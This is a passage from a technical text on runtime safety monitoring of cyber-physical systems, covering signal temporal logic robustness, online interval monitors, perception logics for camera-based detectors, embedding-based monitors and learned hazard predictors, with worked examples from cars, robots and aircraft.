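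In the running example the gap shrinks from 12 to 10, 8, 6 and 4 metres, so the predicate's margin $d - 5$ is 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1. The robustness of "always more than 5 metres" over the readings so far is the smallest margin among them, which here gives the same five numbers. If the monitor raises its alarm at a margin of 1 metre or less, the alarm comes at 3 seconds, one second before the value becomes negative. Like any stricter threshold, this one adds false alarms, here whenever the gap dips to 6 metres and reopens.

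For a single predicate, an alarm at a margin of 1 is the same as an alarm at a gap of 6 metres. Robustness is more useful for long formulas, because one alarm threshold tightens all the predicates by the same amount. It doesn't predict violations, though, because a 6-metre gap has a margin of 1 whether the cars are closing at 2 metres per second or moving apart.

### Soundness and sensor error

Robustness is sound, which means that a signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. A robustness of exactly zero doesn't determine whether the signal satisfies the formula, and papers adopt different conventions for this case.

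The size of the number also carries a guarantee, which Donzé and Maler state as a theorem. If a signal has robustness $r$, any other signal whose predicate values differ from its own by less than $|r|$ at every moment gets the same verdict. Suppose the distance sensor is never wrong by more than 0.5 metres. At 3 seconds the measured margin is 1 metre, so the true gap has stayed above 5 metres at every reading so far. At 4 seconds the measured margin is −1 metre, so the violation is real. With a measured margin of 0.3 metres, either verdict could be right.

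An engineer who knows the maximum error $e$ can therefore choose a threshold that prevents sensor error from causing either missed detections or false alarms at the sampled moments, but not both. Raising an alarm whenever the measured robustness is at most $e$ prevents these missed detections, while waiting until it falls below $-e$ prevents these false alarms. Between the two thresholds, a range $2e$ wide, the measurement can't establish whether there is a violation. Here $e$ is the maximum error in the predicate's value, which may combine errors from several sensors. For "the gap in metres exceeds twice the speed in metres per second", maximum errors of 0.5 metres in the gap and 0.2 metres per second in the speed give $e = 0.5 + 2 \times 0.2 = 0.9$.

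A neural network that estimates distance from images usually has no known maximum error, which the theorem requires. Conformal prediction can instead provide an error bound that holds with a chosen probability.

Fainekos and Pappas define the ideal robustness as the distance from a signal to the nearest signal with the opposite verdict. They prove that the recursive formula never overestimates this distance, though it can underestimate it. For example, the specification "the gap is more than 5 metres or less than 6" is true of every gap, so no error could change its verdict, but at 5.5 metres the recursive formula gives $\max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5$. An underestimate doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but here it would make a monitor with a threshold of 1 raise a false alarm.

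### Intervals for an unfinished trace

The recursion needs every reading within the formula's time bounds, but during a run some have not arrived yet. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) replaces the single number with an interval that contains every robustness value the finished trace could have. A predicate's interval is a single point, its margin, at moments already observed, and the whole range the signal permits at future moments. The minimum and maximum then apply separately to the lower and upper ends, and a negation changes the sign of both ends and swaps them.

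If the upper end falls below zero, no continuation can satisfy the formula, and the verdict is "violated". If the lower end rises above zero, the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise it is "undecided".

Take the rule "whenever the distance is under 8 metres, it returns to at least 8 within 2 seconds", and apply it at 0, 1 and 2 seconds:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,2]}\big(d < 8 \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\, d \ge 8\big).$$

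Since "within 2 seconds" includes the present moment, the rule requires at least one of the three readings starting at each of these times to be 8 metres or more. The margin of a reading is $d - 8$. If the sensor measures from 0 to 100 metres, a future margin can be anything from −8 to 92. Suppose the first four readings are 10, 7, 6 and 9 metres, with margins 2, −1, −2 and 1.

| New reading | Readings from 0 s | Readings from 1 s | Readings from 2 s | Whole rule |
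|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s: 10 m | [2, 92] | [−8, 92] | [−8, 92] | [−8, 92] |
| 1 s: 7 m | [2, 92] | [−1, 92] | [−8, 92] | [−8, 92] |
| 2 s: 6 m | [2, 2] | [−1, 92] | [−2, 92] | [−2, 2] |
| 3 s: 9 m | [2, 2] | [1, 1] | [1, 92] | [1, 1] |

Each of the three middle columns shows a maximum, and the last column shows the minimum of the three. At 3 seconds the interval shrinks to the single value 1. The monitor can then report that the run satisfies the rule and by how much, even though the rule also covers the reading at 4 seconds. If the fourth reading had been 7.5 metres instead of 9, the interval would have shrunk to −0.5, and the monitor would have raised its alarm at 3 seconds.

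This calculation does not always give the exact range of possible values, although Deshmukh and colleagues state that it does. The range can be too wide when a higher reading increases the robustness of one predicate and decreases that of another. For "more than 5 metres or less than 6", every possible next reading gives a robustness of at least 0.5, but the calculation handles the two predicates separately and returns [−5, 95]. The monitor's verdicts are still correct, but some come later than those of the automaton-based monitor, which always gives its verdict at the earliest possible step.

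### Keeping the cost low

A simple implementation would recompute every minimum and maximum at each new reading. The faster method uses Lemire's algorithm from *Streaming Maximum-Minimum Filter Using No More than Three Comparisons per Element*. To track the maximum over a moving window, the algorithm keeps a list of candidates in decreasing order. When a new value arrives, it deletes all smaller values from the end of the list, since they are also older and can never be the maximum again. It then appends the new value and drops the first entry if that entry has left the window. The first remaining entry is the maximum.

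With the margins 2, −1, −2 and 1 and a window of three readings, the list grows from (2) to (2, −1) and then to (2, −1, −2). At 3 seconds, the arrival of 1 removes −2 and −1, and the 2 is dropped because it is too old. The remaining 1 is the value in the table for the readings from 1 second onwards.

Each value enters the list once and leaves it once, so the average work per reading doesn't depend on the length of the window. Finding both the maximum and the minimum takes at most three comparisons per reading on average, for any data. For a window of 200 readings, or ten seconds of data at 20 readings per second, the simple method needs 398 comparisons per reading. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, Lemire's program processed a million values in about 0.15 seconds.

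Deshmukh and colleagues arrange the formula as a tree, with a queue of intervals for each operator. A new reading updates the predicates at the bottom, and the changes move upwards. An "always" without a time limit needs only limited memory, because the monitor keeps just the minimum of all values that can no longer change. For the 8-metre rule, it also keeps the last two seconds of readings.

They tested the method on simulations, where a monitor saves time by stopping a run as soon as the verdict is certain. For one requirement on a diesel engine, it stopped 801 of 1,000 runs early and cut the total time from 33.4 hours to 26.2. When no run could stop early, monitoring added less than 0.2% to the total time. In a second test, on students' programs for a simulated robot, recomputing everything at each step took about 45 to 84 times as long as the new algorithm for eight of nine formulas.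 For the ninth, it took 13 times as long, and monitoring added about 10% to the simulation time, so monitoring time still depends on the formula.

### Weaknesses of the measure

Robustness can compare quantities that have different units. Suppose the car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead and below 30 metres per second. At a gap of 8 metres and a speed of 28 metres per second, the margins are 3 and 2, so the robustness is the smaller margin, 2. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour, the speed margin becomes 7.2 and the robustness becomes 3. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 2.5 would raise an alarm in the first case but not in the second. Changing units doesn't change the sign of the robustness, so the verdict stays the same, but the size of the robustness has no physical meaning. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues,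 2026) suggests dividing each quantity by its known operating range. The engineer then has to decide how many metres are worth one metre per second, and that decision affects the alarms.

A minimum or maximum also depends on a single instant. One faulty reading of 2 metres gives "always more than 5 metres" a robustness of −3, the same as a minute of tailgating at 2 metres. Averaging the margin over time would distinguish these cases, but it is unsound because a run with margins of 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1 violates the rule yet has a positive average of 3.

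The same problem affects deadlines. Donzé and Maler compare signals that must become positive at some point within an interval. One is positive for much of the interval, another has a brief spike, and a third becomes positive just before the deadline. All three have the same peak and therefore the same robustness, but a slight delay would make the third a violation. In the table above, the gap returns to 9 metres at the last permitted reading. If it had stayed at 6 metres for one more second, the run would have violated the rule, but the margin of 1 metre does not reflect this. Donzé and Maler therefore define a second measure, time robustness, which is an amount by which events can shift in time without changing the verdict.

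When a requirement must hold at all times, the upper end of the interval reflects only the worst instant so far. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose speed must always stay below 10. The vehicle exceeds the limit at time 20 and peaks at 15 at time 30, when the upper end reaches −5. It is back under the limit at time 35 and breaks it again from 40 to 45, but the upper end stays at −5 throughout, so an operator who looks only at this number sees neither the recovery nor the second violation.

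Their alternative measures how far the current instant is from contributing to a violation. For a plain speed limit, this is the current margin, but the method also covers nested formulas. The ordinary upper bound is the smallest value the method has produced so far. On four requirements for simulated car engines and transmissions, the method took 15 to 81 milliseconds per run, compared with 15 to 42 for the ordinary interval monitor. Each run took about a second to simulate.

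Finally, robustness at the sampled moments doesn't by itself show whether the signal obeyed the rule between them. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which it does, mainly that the signal can't move further between samples than the computed margin. Suppose the gap changes by at most $L$ metres per second and readings arrive every $\Delta$ seconds. Any moment between two readings is within $\Delta/2$ of one of them, so the gap at that moment differs from that reading by at most $L\Delta/2$. At 2 metres per second and one reading per second, this bound is 1 metre, so a robustness above 1 proves that the car also obeyed the rule between readings. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 30 metres per second, the bound is 15 metres, which makes the check useless, but 20 readings per second reduce it to 0.75 metres. Formulas with deadlines also need the time between readings to be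 short compared with the deadline.

### RTAMT

*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes an open-source library that generates STL monitors from formulas written as text. The library can generate monitors for Python programs, robots that use the Robot Operating System, and models in the simulation program Simulink.

For formulas about the future, RTAMT waits instead of computing intervals. It adds up the nested time bounds to find how far ahead the formula extends, then shifts the formula back by that amount so that it refers to the past. The 8-metre rule in the table extends 2 + 2 = 4 seconds ahead, so RTAMT would output its robustness at 4 seconds, one second after the interval method determines it. An engineer can reduce the wait to 2 seconds by leaving out the outer "always" and having the monitor evaluate the rest of the formula at every step.

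On a desktop computer, the slowest version took about 0.5 milliseconds per reading. In a separate comparison, the C++ version was roughly ten times faster than the Python one. Either is fast enough for a controller that acts 20 times a second.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested RTAMT on a simulated Toyota household robot with separate formulas for collisions, perception, path planning and motor control. They made the path planner fail, and the robot hit a desk. The robustness of the path-planning formula, "the planned path stays more than 0.2 metres from every obstacle", became negative before the collision formula's robustness did, while the perception and control formulas still held. The alarm came before the collision and pointed to the faulty component. The collision formula used true positions that only a simulator provides, but the path formula used the robot's own perception and could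 run on a real robot. The test used one planted fault, and they note that a component can violate its formula without causing the whole system to fail.

RTAMT also supports a version of STL that separates a system's inputs from its outputs. In one example, a request counts when its signal reaches 3, and a grant signal must then reach 3 within 5 time units. The request reaches 4, but the grant reaches only 1. Ordinary robustness is −1, because the smallest change that would satisfy the formula is to lower the request until it no longer counts. The system can't change its inputs, so −2, the grant's shortfall, is more useful. Similarly, a following car can't control how hard the car ahead brakes, even when its rule depends on that braking.

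### Signal first-order logic

STL can require the gap to settle near 20 metres, but not near whatever distance the driver happens to choose. Signal first-order logic can, because its formulas can include "there is a value" and "there is a time". If a car cuts in at time $t$, one can require the gap to settle within 10 seconds and stay within 0.5 metres of some constant level $r$ for 8 seconds:

$$\exists r\;\exists c \in [0,10]\;\forall s \in [0,8]:\; |d(t + c + s) - r| \le 0.5.$$

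Chalupa and colleagues gave this logic a robustness measure and the first published tool for monitoring it during a run. The measure takes the maximum over all choices for "there is" and the minimum for "for all". The best level $r$ lies halfway between the highest and lowest values in a window, so the robustness is 0.5 minus half the signal's range in the 8-second window where that range is smallest. In their worked example, the signal in that window ranges from 1.75 to 3, so the robustness is $0.5 - 0.625 = -0.125$. The monitor can't output this number until 18 seconds after $t$, when the last possible window has ended.

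A computer can't try every value of $r$, so the algorithm represents the signal as line segments, treats the possible choices as regions bounded by linear inequalities, and finds the maximum on their edges. This takes far more computation than a moving maximum. The monitor was tested on a laptop with a drone that a neural network steered among eight others. Checking three rules on speed, smoothness and separation took 0.021 seconds on average per new piece of signal, well within the drone's control interval of 0.1 seconds.

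The second test used a simplified F-16 fighter jet with a reading every 0.033 seconds. The rule was that whenever the altitude falls below 500 metres, the jet must climb to at least 700 within 10 seconds and stay there for another 10. The monitor took 0.21 seconds to process each new piece of signal, and 0.532 seconds when it also checked altitude and airspeed limits. Chalupa and colleagues consider this too slow for control but fast enough for warnings. That seems optimistic, because the delay accumulates. A monitor that took 0.21 seconds for every reading would be almost three minutes behind by the end of a 33-second flight. The recovery rule can also be written in STL as $\mathbf{G}(h < 500 \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}\,h \ge 700)$, where $h$ is the altitude, and the moving-window algorithm then handles each reading with a few comparisons.

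## When a specification-based monitor is wrong

Compiled monitors are known as correct by construction because a proof guarantees that their verdicts follow from the formula and the readings so far. The proof does not guarantee that the formula holds on exactly the safe runs, that the monitor can evaluate every predicate, or that the readings are accurate. Any of these conditions can be false, since they depend on the cars, sensors and roads. If all three hold, the monitor never raises a false alarm and misses only violations that no finite trace reveals.

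### Whether the formula describes the danger

A monitor that checks whether a car keeps at least 5 metres from the car ahead can apply that rule correctly and still be wrong about danger. In a traffic jam at walking pace, a gap of 4.5 metres is harmless, so the monitor's alarm is a false alarm. At 30 metres per second, a car covers a 6-metre gap in a fifth of a second, but the monitor raises no alarm, which is a missed detection.

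A model of how cars move can fix this rule. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes a method that starts from a requirement such as "keep at least 1 foot from other cars" and derives the distance the car needs at each speed. The resulting monitor acts before a collision becomes inevitable. Its correctness then depends on the model's accuracy, for example about how well the tyres grip a wet road.

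One defence of formulas is that people can read them and notice such mistakes. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods. Participants judged whether a set of STL constraints would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a grid-based capture-the-flag game. On average they were right 45% of the time. They also tended to approve specifications, which made them more accurate on valid ones and less accurate on invalid ones. Wrongly approving a specification is the dangerous error for a monitor, because an incomplete formula gives no alarm for the hazard it leaves out. The result may not carry over from a grid game to a braking system, but it suggests that a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a specification is complete.

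### Variables that the monitor cannot observe

*Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes system-level variables from observable variables. System-level variables describe the actual state of the car and its surroundings, such as the true gap or the type of road. Observable variables are the data the monitor receives, such as camera images, radar data and the car's own speed. Engineers usually write safety requirements about system-level variables, but the monitor has access only to observable ones.

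Let $\Omega$ be the function that turns a system-level trace $\sigma$ into the observable trace $\Omega(\sigma)$. Different system-level traces can produce the same observable trace. Suppose that in two runs the car's radar measures 6.5 metres to the bumper of the truck ahead. In run $\sigma_1$ the truck is empty. In run $\sigma_2$ it carries pipes that stick out 2 metres beyond the bumper, above the radar beam, so the true gap is 4.5 metres. If all other readings match, then $\Omega(\sigma_1) = \Omega(\sigma_2)$.

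A monitor $M$ computes its verdict from the observable trace, so $M(\Omega(\sigma_1)) = M(\Omega(\sigma_2))$. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the first run, and if it doesn't, it misses the danger in the second. Randomizing the verdict doesn't help. A monitor that raises an alarm with probability $p$ on these readings has a false-alarm probability of $p$ in the first run and a missed-detection probability of $1-p$ in the second, which add up to 1. This is true of both compiled formulas and neural networks. To tell the two runs apart, the monitor needs more information, such as readings from a second radar mounted higher up.

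To avoid all missed detections, a monitor must reject any observable trace that an unsafe system-level trace could have produced. Nesterini and colleagues point out that it would then reject most traces, since almost any truck might be carrying pipes. They prefer to account for how often each case occurs. If a fraction $q$ of the runs with these readings is unsafe, and a missed detection is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, then raising the alarm does less harm on average when $qc > 1-q$, or $q > 1/(1+c)$. With $c = 100$, the alarm is worthwhile once about 1% of such runs are unsafe. The 5-metre formula doesn't contain $q$, so someone has to estimate $q$ from data.

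With a model of the system, engineers can check before deployment whether hidden faults will show up in the readings. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, calls a system diagnosable if, after every fault, the observations eventually rule out all fault-free runs. For example, suppose an insulin pump reports "normal" at every step while it is unblocked. If a blockage always leads to a "low pressure" reading two steps later, the system is diagnosable with a fixed delay. If the pump keeps reporting "normal" forever after a blockage, no monitor can detect it. If the "low pressure" reading always arrives but can take arbitrarily long, the system is still diagnosable, but a monitor may detect the blockage too late for a patient who needs insulin within the hour.

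Bollig's monitors output a question mark while the observations leave both possibilities open. This is accurate, but an engineer still has to decide whether the fallback controller takes over on a question mark, and so still has to trade false alarms against missed detections.

### Noisy and manipulated readings

If a sensor's maximum error is known, a threshold can prevent either missed detections or false alarms, but not both. That analysis treats every reading's error as unrelated to the others, and real sensors often have a calibration error that stays the same throughout a run. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, therefore split the error in two:

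$$m_t = x_t + \Delta + \varepsilon_t, \qquad |\Delta| \le \delta, \quad |\varepsilon_t| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $m_t$ is the measurement, $x_t$ the true value, $\Delta$ the unknown constant offset and $\varepsilon_t$ the random error at step $t$.

One example is a warehouse robot that adds up measured distances to track its position. Each measurement can be off by up to 0.9 because of calibration and by up to another 0.1 at random. If the robot makes ten moves to the right and ten to the left, the calibration error cancels, since it pushes the estimate one way on the outward moves and the other way on the return. The random errors can still add up, so the position can be wrong by at most 2. Ordinary interval arithmetic ignores the cancellation and adds the maximum errors of all 20 moves, which gives a bound of 20. The new language, RLola, represents each unknown error by a symbol and keeps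 track of such cancellations, which avoids many false alarms.

A constant sensor offset also links verdicts at different times. Suppose a truck in a convoy must stay between 5 and 9 metres behind the one ahead, and its sensor's only error is a constant offset of at most 0.5 metres in either direction. The sensor reads 4.7 metres and later 9.3. Either reading alone could come from a safe gap. But the first gap was safe only if the offset is at most −0.3 metres, and the second only if it is at least 0.3, so the truck must have broken the rule at least once. A monitor that judges each reading separately misses this violation.

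The online monitor in the warehouse example also missed a violation. It raises an alarm when more than 65% of the range of possible positions lies outside the permitted area. At two points on the robot's path the share was lower, so the monitor raised no alarm. An offline analysis of the whole recording proved that no single calibration error could make both points safe. Finkbeiner and colleagues accept this loss of precision because an exact online monitor would have to store equations for every past step, and its memory use would grow without limit.

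All of this assumes that errors stay within known bounds. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves that an attacker who controls enough measurement channels can make a safe run and an unsafe run look identical. The readings then cannot be used to determine whether the fallback should take over, and no average error rate describes this failure.

### Predicates from camera images

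A car with only a camera needs a neural network to estimate the gap for the 5-metre rule, and rules about pedestrians need even more processing. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) uses a typical sequence of steps. A neural network called YOLO draws a box around each object in the image and assigns it a class, such as "cyclist", and a confidence between 0 and 1. A tracking program then gives each object a number, which is meant to stay the same from frame to frame. The monitor receives the boxes, classes, confidences and numbers.

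The formula is still exact, but its predicates are now the outputs of trained models. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian, the rule "the car keeps 2 metres from every detected pedestrian" remains satisfied while the car drives into that person. Classification errors matter too. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) report in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* that in the fatal Uber accident in Tempe in 2018, different sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software did not assign her a single consistent class and so could not predict her path.

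### Logics for perception

One response is to monitor the detector itself by checking whether its outputs are consistent over time. STL is awkward for this because it needs a fixed list of signals, while the number of objects can change from frame to frame. Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL), introduced in 2018, adds "for every object" and "there is an object" to temporal logic. It can also store the time when an object appeared, so a formula can compare the object's class or confidence at that time with its class or confidence in later frames. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* applies TQTL to YOLO and another detector, SqueezeDet, and argues that such checks give useful information even without hand-labelled data.

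Spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL) adds operations on regions, such as the overlap of two boxes. Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested it on six consecutive frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. One rule requires an object to keep its class until it disappears. The monitor reported a violation because the object detector SqueezeDet labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third frame.

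With other rules, detector errors cause monitor errors. One rule was meant to describe scenes in which every other car drives at least as fast as the camera car, so it requires that no car's box ever grows. In the recording, one car's box grew by about 1.5% between two frames and then stayed about the same size, which violated the rule. The growth was probably detector jitter rather than the car getting closer.

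A tracking error had the opposite effect. Under the rule, an object that leaves the image on the right may reappear only from the right during the next second. A pedestrian near the right edge moved further right and disappeared. The tracker had given the pedestrian the ID numbers 4, 3 and 5 in turn. It then gave number 3 to someone in the middle of the image, so the monitor never detected that anybody had left. The formula was satisfied, and would have been wherever the pedestrian reappeared.

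STPL did find real mistakes in the labels of KITTI, a dataset that researchers use to train and test trackers. One rule allowed objects to disappear from the middle of the image only behind other objects. Checking this rule revealed inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the dataset's 21 recordings.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues check complete recordings, whereas PerceMon runs alongside the detector, using a closely related logic. In a driving simulator, Balakrishnan and colleagues monitored two rules. The first requires that any object with confidence above 0.8, away from the image edges, was already there in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7:

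$$\forall i\,\Big(P(i) > 0.8 \wedge \mathit{inner}(i) \rightarrow \mathbf{Y}\,\exists j\,\big(j = i \wedge P(j) > 0.7\big)\Big),$$

where $P$ is the confidence and $\mathbf{Y}$ means "in the previous frame". The condition on edges prevents false alarms from objects that enter or leave the view normally. It doesn't help when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. If YOLO detects the person at once with high confidence, as it should, the monitor reports an inconsistency.

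The second rule requires each object's box to overlap its previous box by at least 30%. The published formula has the form

$$\forall i\;\mathbf{Y}\,\exists j\,\big(j = i \rightarrow \mathit{overlap}(i,j) \ge 0.3\big).$$

This formula does not express the rule. If the previous frame contained any other object, taking that object as $j$ makes "$j = i$" false and the implication true, so the formula holds however far the boxes jumped. Replacing "there is" with "for all" would fix it. The error may be only in the printed version, but it shows that even specialists can write a formula that does not match the sentence beside it.

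The monitor took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and 0.5 to 0.6 milliseconds with ten. That is fast enough for any camera, though the time rises steeply with the number of objects. The experiments measured speed, not how many of the detector's failures the rules catch. Rules of this kind can only reveal outputs that contradict each other, so they can't reveal a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame.

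### Embedding Temporal Logic

Perception logics need a detector for every concept in the formula. A rule about a robot holding a cup requires a network that recognises holding, and a later rule about dropping may require another. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces these detectors with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network, called the encoder, computes from images. Encoders tend to give similar scenes similar embeddings, so an engineer can define a concept by supplying a few reference images of it.

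A predicate in Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) consists of a set $Z$ of reference embeddings, a distance function $d$, a way of combining the distances (usually the minimum), a comparison and a threshold $\varepsilon$. In the usual case, the predicate is true at time $t$ if the current embedding $z_t$ is close enough to at least one reference:

$$\min_{g \in Z} d(z_t, g) \le \varepsilon.$$

"Not", "and" and "until" combine these predicates as in LTL. The robustness of a predicate is $\varepsilon$ minus the distance, and the usual minimum and maximum rules extend it to whole formulas. In one example, the concept is "object not grasped", the threshold $\varepsilon$ is 0.409, and the distances in four consecutive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The predicate's robustness in these frames is 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018, so "always not grasped" is violated at the fourth frame, when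 the gripper closes on the object.

Nobody could choose 0.409 by reasoning about grippers, because distances between embeddings have no physical unit. The threshold has to come from labelled runs. One option maximises the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of frames reported as showing the concept that really do) and recall (the share of frames showing it that the monitor reports):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

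The other option uses conformal prediction to set a threshold so that, with a chosen probability, the monitor detects the concept in every frame of a new run where it appears. Kapoor and colleagues call an ETL monitor semantically correct if it always gives the same verdict as a monitor with access to the true state. Their experiments measure how closely ETL monitors meet this standard.

The first test used 100 runs of a simulated car, 40 of them for calibration. For the predicate "the car is in goal area A", the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. The paper describes this as the safer setting, but that depends on the requirement. If the car must reach A, a false report that it has arrived hides a failure, and the conformal threshold makes such reports more common. Higher recall is safer when the predicate describes a danger, because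 the monitor then misses fewer dangerous states. For the danger zone in this experiment, however, the conformal threshold lowered recall slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92.

Precision for the danger zone was about 0.7, so roughly three in ten frames reported as dangerous were false alarms. The monitor's output matched the true state in 96.5% of frames. These figures imply that the car was in the zone only about 7% of the time, so a monitor that never reported danger would have been correct in about 93% of frames. The monitor identified every run in which the car visited A and then B.

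On three simulated tasks with robot arms, ETL reached a mean F1 of 0.817. Two detectors that learn what images from successful runs look like scored 0.790 and 0.751. ETL clearly beat both only on stacking blocks, where it scored 0.897 against 0.844 and 0.852. On sorting blocks, the hardest task, all three scored below 0.6. On picking and placing an object, the detector with the higher mean scored 0.992 and ETL scored 0.961. With the conformal threshold, ETL's mean fell to 0.789, about the same as that detector's.

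The team tested whether the monitor recognised each phase of a task in real-robot recordings from DROID, a public dataset. ETL's mean F1 was 0.813, against 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024 that answered questions about the images. The comparison covers five episodes, and the vision-language model did better on the one with the most phases. It is little evidence of how ETL would compare with the much stronger vision-language models now available. ETL also had the advantage of an encoder trained on DROID, which separated the phases better than general-purpose encoders.

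A monitor can be wrong because its encoder fails to separate two concepts. In a further test on 15 DROID episodes, each containing a grasp followed by a release, the "release" predicate had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.162, and it agreed with the true state in 16.3% of frames. The monitor must therefore have reported a release in nearly every frame. An open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go of an object.

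The monitor nevertheless got the order of events right in all 15 episodes. This is weak evidence that it can detect a release, because the release predicate is almost always true and so will be true at some point after the grasp, whatever the robot does. If the robot had never let go, the monitor would probably still have reported success. An engineer could instead use the images only to recognise an open gripper, and use the temporal part of the formula to define a release as "the gripper is open now and held something earlier".

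## Monitors trained to recognise danger or unfamiliar inputs

A learning-based monitor is trained on recorded or simulated runs, so engineers do not have to write a formula for every danger. There are two kinds. A hazard predictor learns from runs labelled safe or unsafe and estimates whether the current run is likely to become unsafe. A novelty detector learns only from normal runs and raises an alarm when the current input differs from them. Both usually compute a score and compare it with an alarm threshold.

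### Labels, horizon and training

To label the moments of a run for a hazard predictor, engineers choose an unsafe set $U$ and a prediction horizon of $H$ steps. The label of step $t$ is

$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system enters } U \text{ within } H \text{ steps after } t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the running example, the gap to the car ahead shrinks from 12 to 4 metres in four seconds. With a horizon of one second, the only reading before the violation labelled 1 is the one at 3 seconds, so even a perfect predictor warns just one second ahead. A four-second horizon also gives the label 1 to the reading of 12 metres at time 0, but that label is much harder to predict because most drives that start with a 12-metre gap end safely.

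More training doesn't remove this uncertainty. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the probability of a violation within the horizon, given the system's true history. A monitor has only its readings, so it minimises mean squared error by averaging the risk over all histories that fit them. If 30 of every 100 drives with the same readings end in a violation, the ideal output is 0.3.

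The usual training objective leads to the same answer. For an output $p$ between 0 and 1, the network pays a penalty called the cross-entropy loss,

$$-\ell \log p - (1-\ell)\log(1-p).$$

At a dangerous moment, the penalty is about 0.11 for an output of 0.9 and about 2.3 for an output of 0.1. If 30 of 100 identical inputs have the label 1, the total penalty is lowest at $p = 0.3$. The formula penalises missed detections and false alarms equally, so an engineer who considers one worse than the other has to account for that afterwards, when setting the threshold.

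The simplest way to get labels is to start a simulator in some state, run it for $H$ steps and record whether the system entered $U$. If failures are rare, engineers can inject faults, for example by adding noise to the images or moving the camera, but the network may then learn to recognise little besides the injected fault. Reachability analysis computes the whole set of states that lead to $U$, which labels every state at once.

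### Neural predictive monitoring

Neural predictive monitoring trains a network to predict whether a system can reach an unsafe state from its current state within the horizon, because computing reachability during a run would take too long. The original method needed the exact state. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) extended it to monitors that receive only a short history of noisy and incomplete readings.

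They tried two designs. The end-to-end version maps the readings directly to a verdict. The two-step version reconstructs the sequence of states with one network and classifies that sequence with another. They finally trained both networks together so that the classifier's training inputs would include reconstruction errors.

They tested the designs on six simulated systems, with 50,000 training sequences and 10,000 test sequences for each. One system was a helicopter controller with 28 state variables. The monitor received only a noisy altitude measurement and had to predict whether the altitude would fall below zero within five steps. The two-step version made 8 missed detections and 8 false alarms in the 10,000 tests. It made more errors on an inverted pendulum, with 91 missed detections and 66 false alarms. There, the monitor received a noisy measurement related to the pendulum's energy,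 while the safety limit was on its angle.

A further classifier learned to reject verdicts that were likely to be wrong. It used two numbers from conformal prediction, which compares a new case with held-out ones. Confidence measures how clearly the held-out cases rule out the opposite verdict, and credibility measures how well the input fits the held-out cases with the same verdict. For the pendulum, the classifier caught 81 of the 91 missed detections and 63 of the 66 false alarms. It rejected 10% of all verdicts in total. About six in seven of the rejected verdicts were correct, so a fallback controller that took over at every rejection would usually do so when the monitor was right.

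Cairoli and colleagues then used the rule to choose new training examples from the inputs on which the monitor was uncertain. One round cut the average rejection rate of the two-step version from 9% to 6%. The monitor is fast enough for runtime use, since a prediction took about a microsecond and computing confidence and credibility took up to 2 milliseconds.

The low error rates measure how well a network imitates a simulator. The test sequences came from the same simulator as the training data, with the same noise. Each system was also deterministic, so one simulation was enough to determine each label. A monitor for a car in traffic would face inputs and noise that differ from its training data, and the same situation could lead to different outcomes.

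### Reachability labels for a taxiing aircraft

A hazard predictor that takes camera images as input needs labelled images for training. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) obtained these labels for a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft counts as unsafe once it leaves the runway.

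Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the edge of the runway, negative outside it. The value of a state is the smallest distance on the run that starts there:

$$V(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le 10\,\text{s}} l(x_\tau).$$

$V(x)$ is the STL robustness of "the aircraft stays on the runway for the next 10 seconds", calculated for every possible starting state $x$. States with $V(x) \le 0$ form the backward reachable tube, the set of starting states from which the controller steers the aircraft off the runway within that time.

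Simulating a million starts at about six seconds each would take roughly 70 days. In the faster method, a network learns the value $V$ of a state using the fact that $V$ is the smaller of the state's own distance and the value of the state a moment later. This requires one image per sampled state and no complete runs, and it took about 15 hours. An image then gets the label "danger" if the simulator rendered it from a state inside the tube. The labels are approximate because they come from a trained network.

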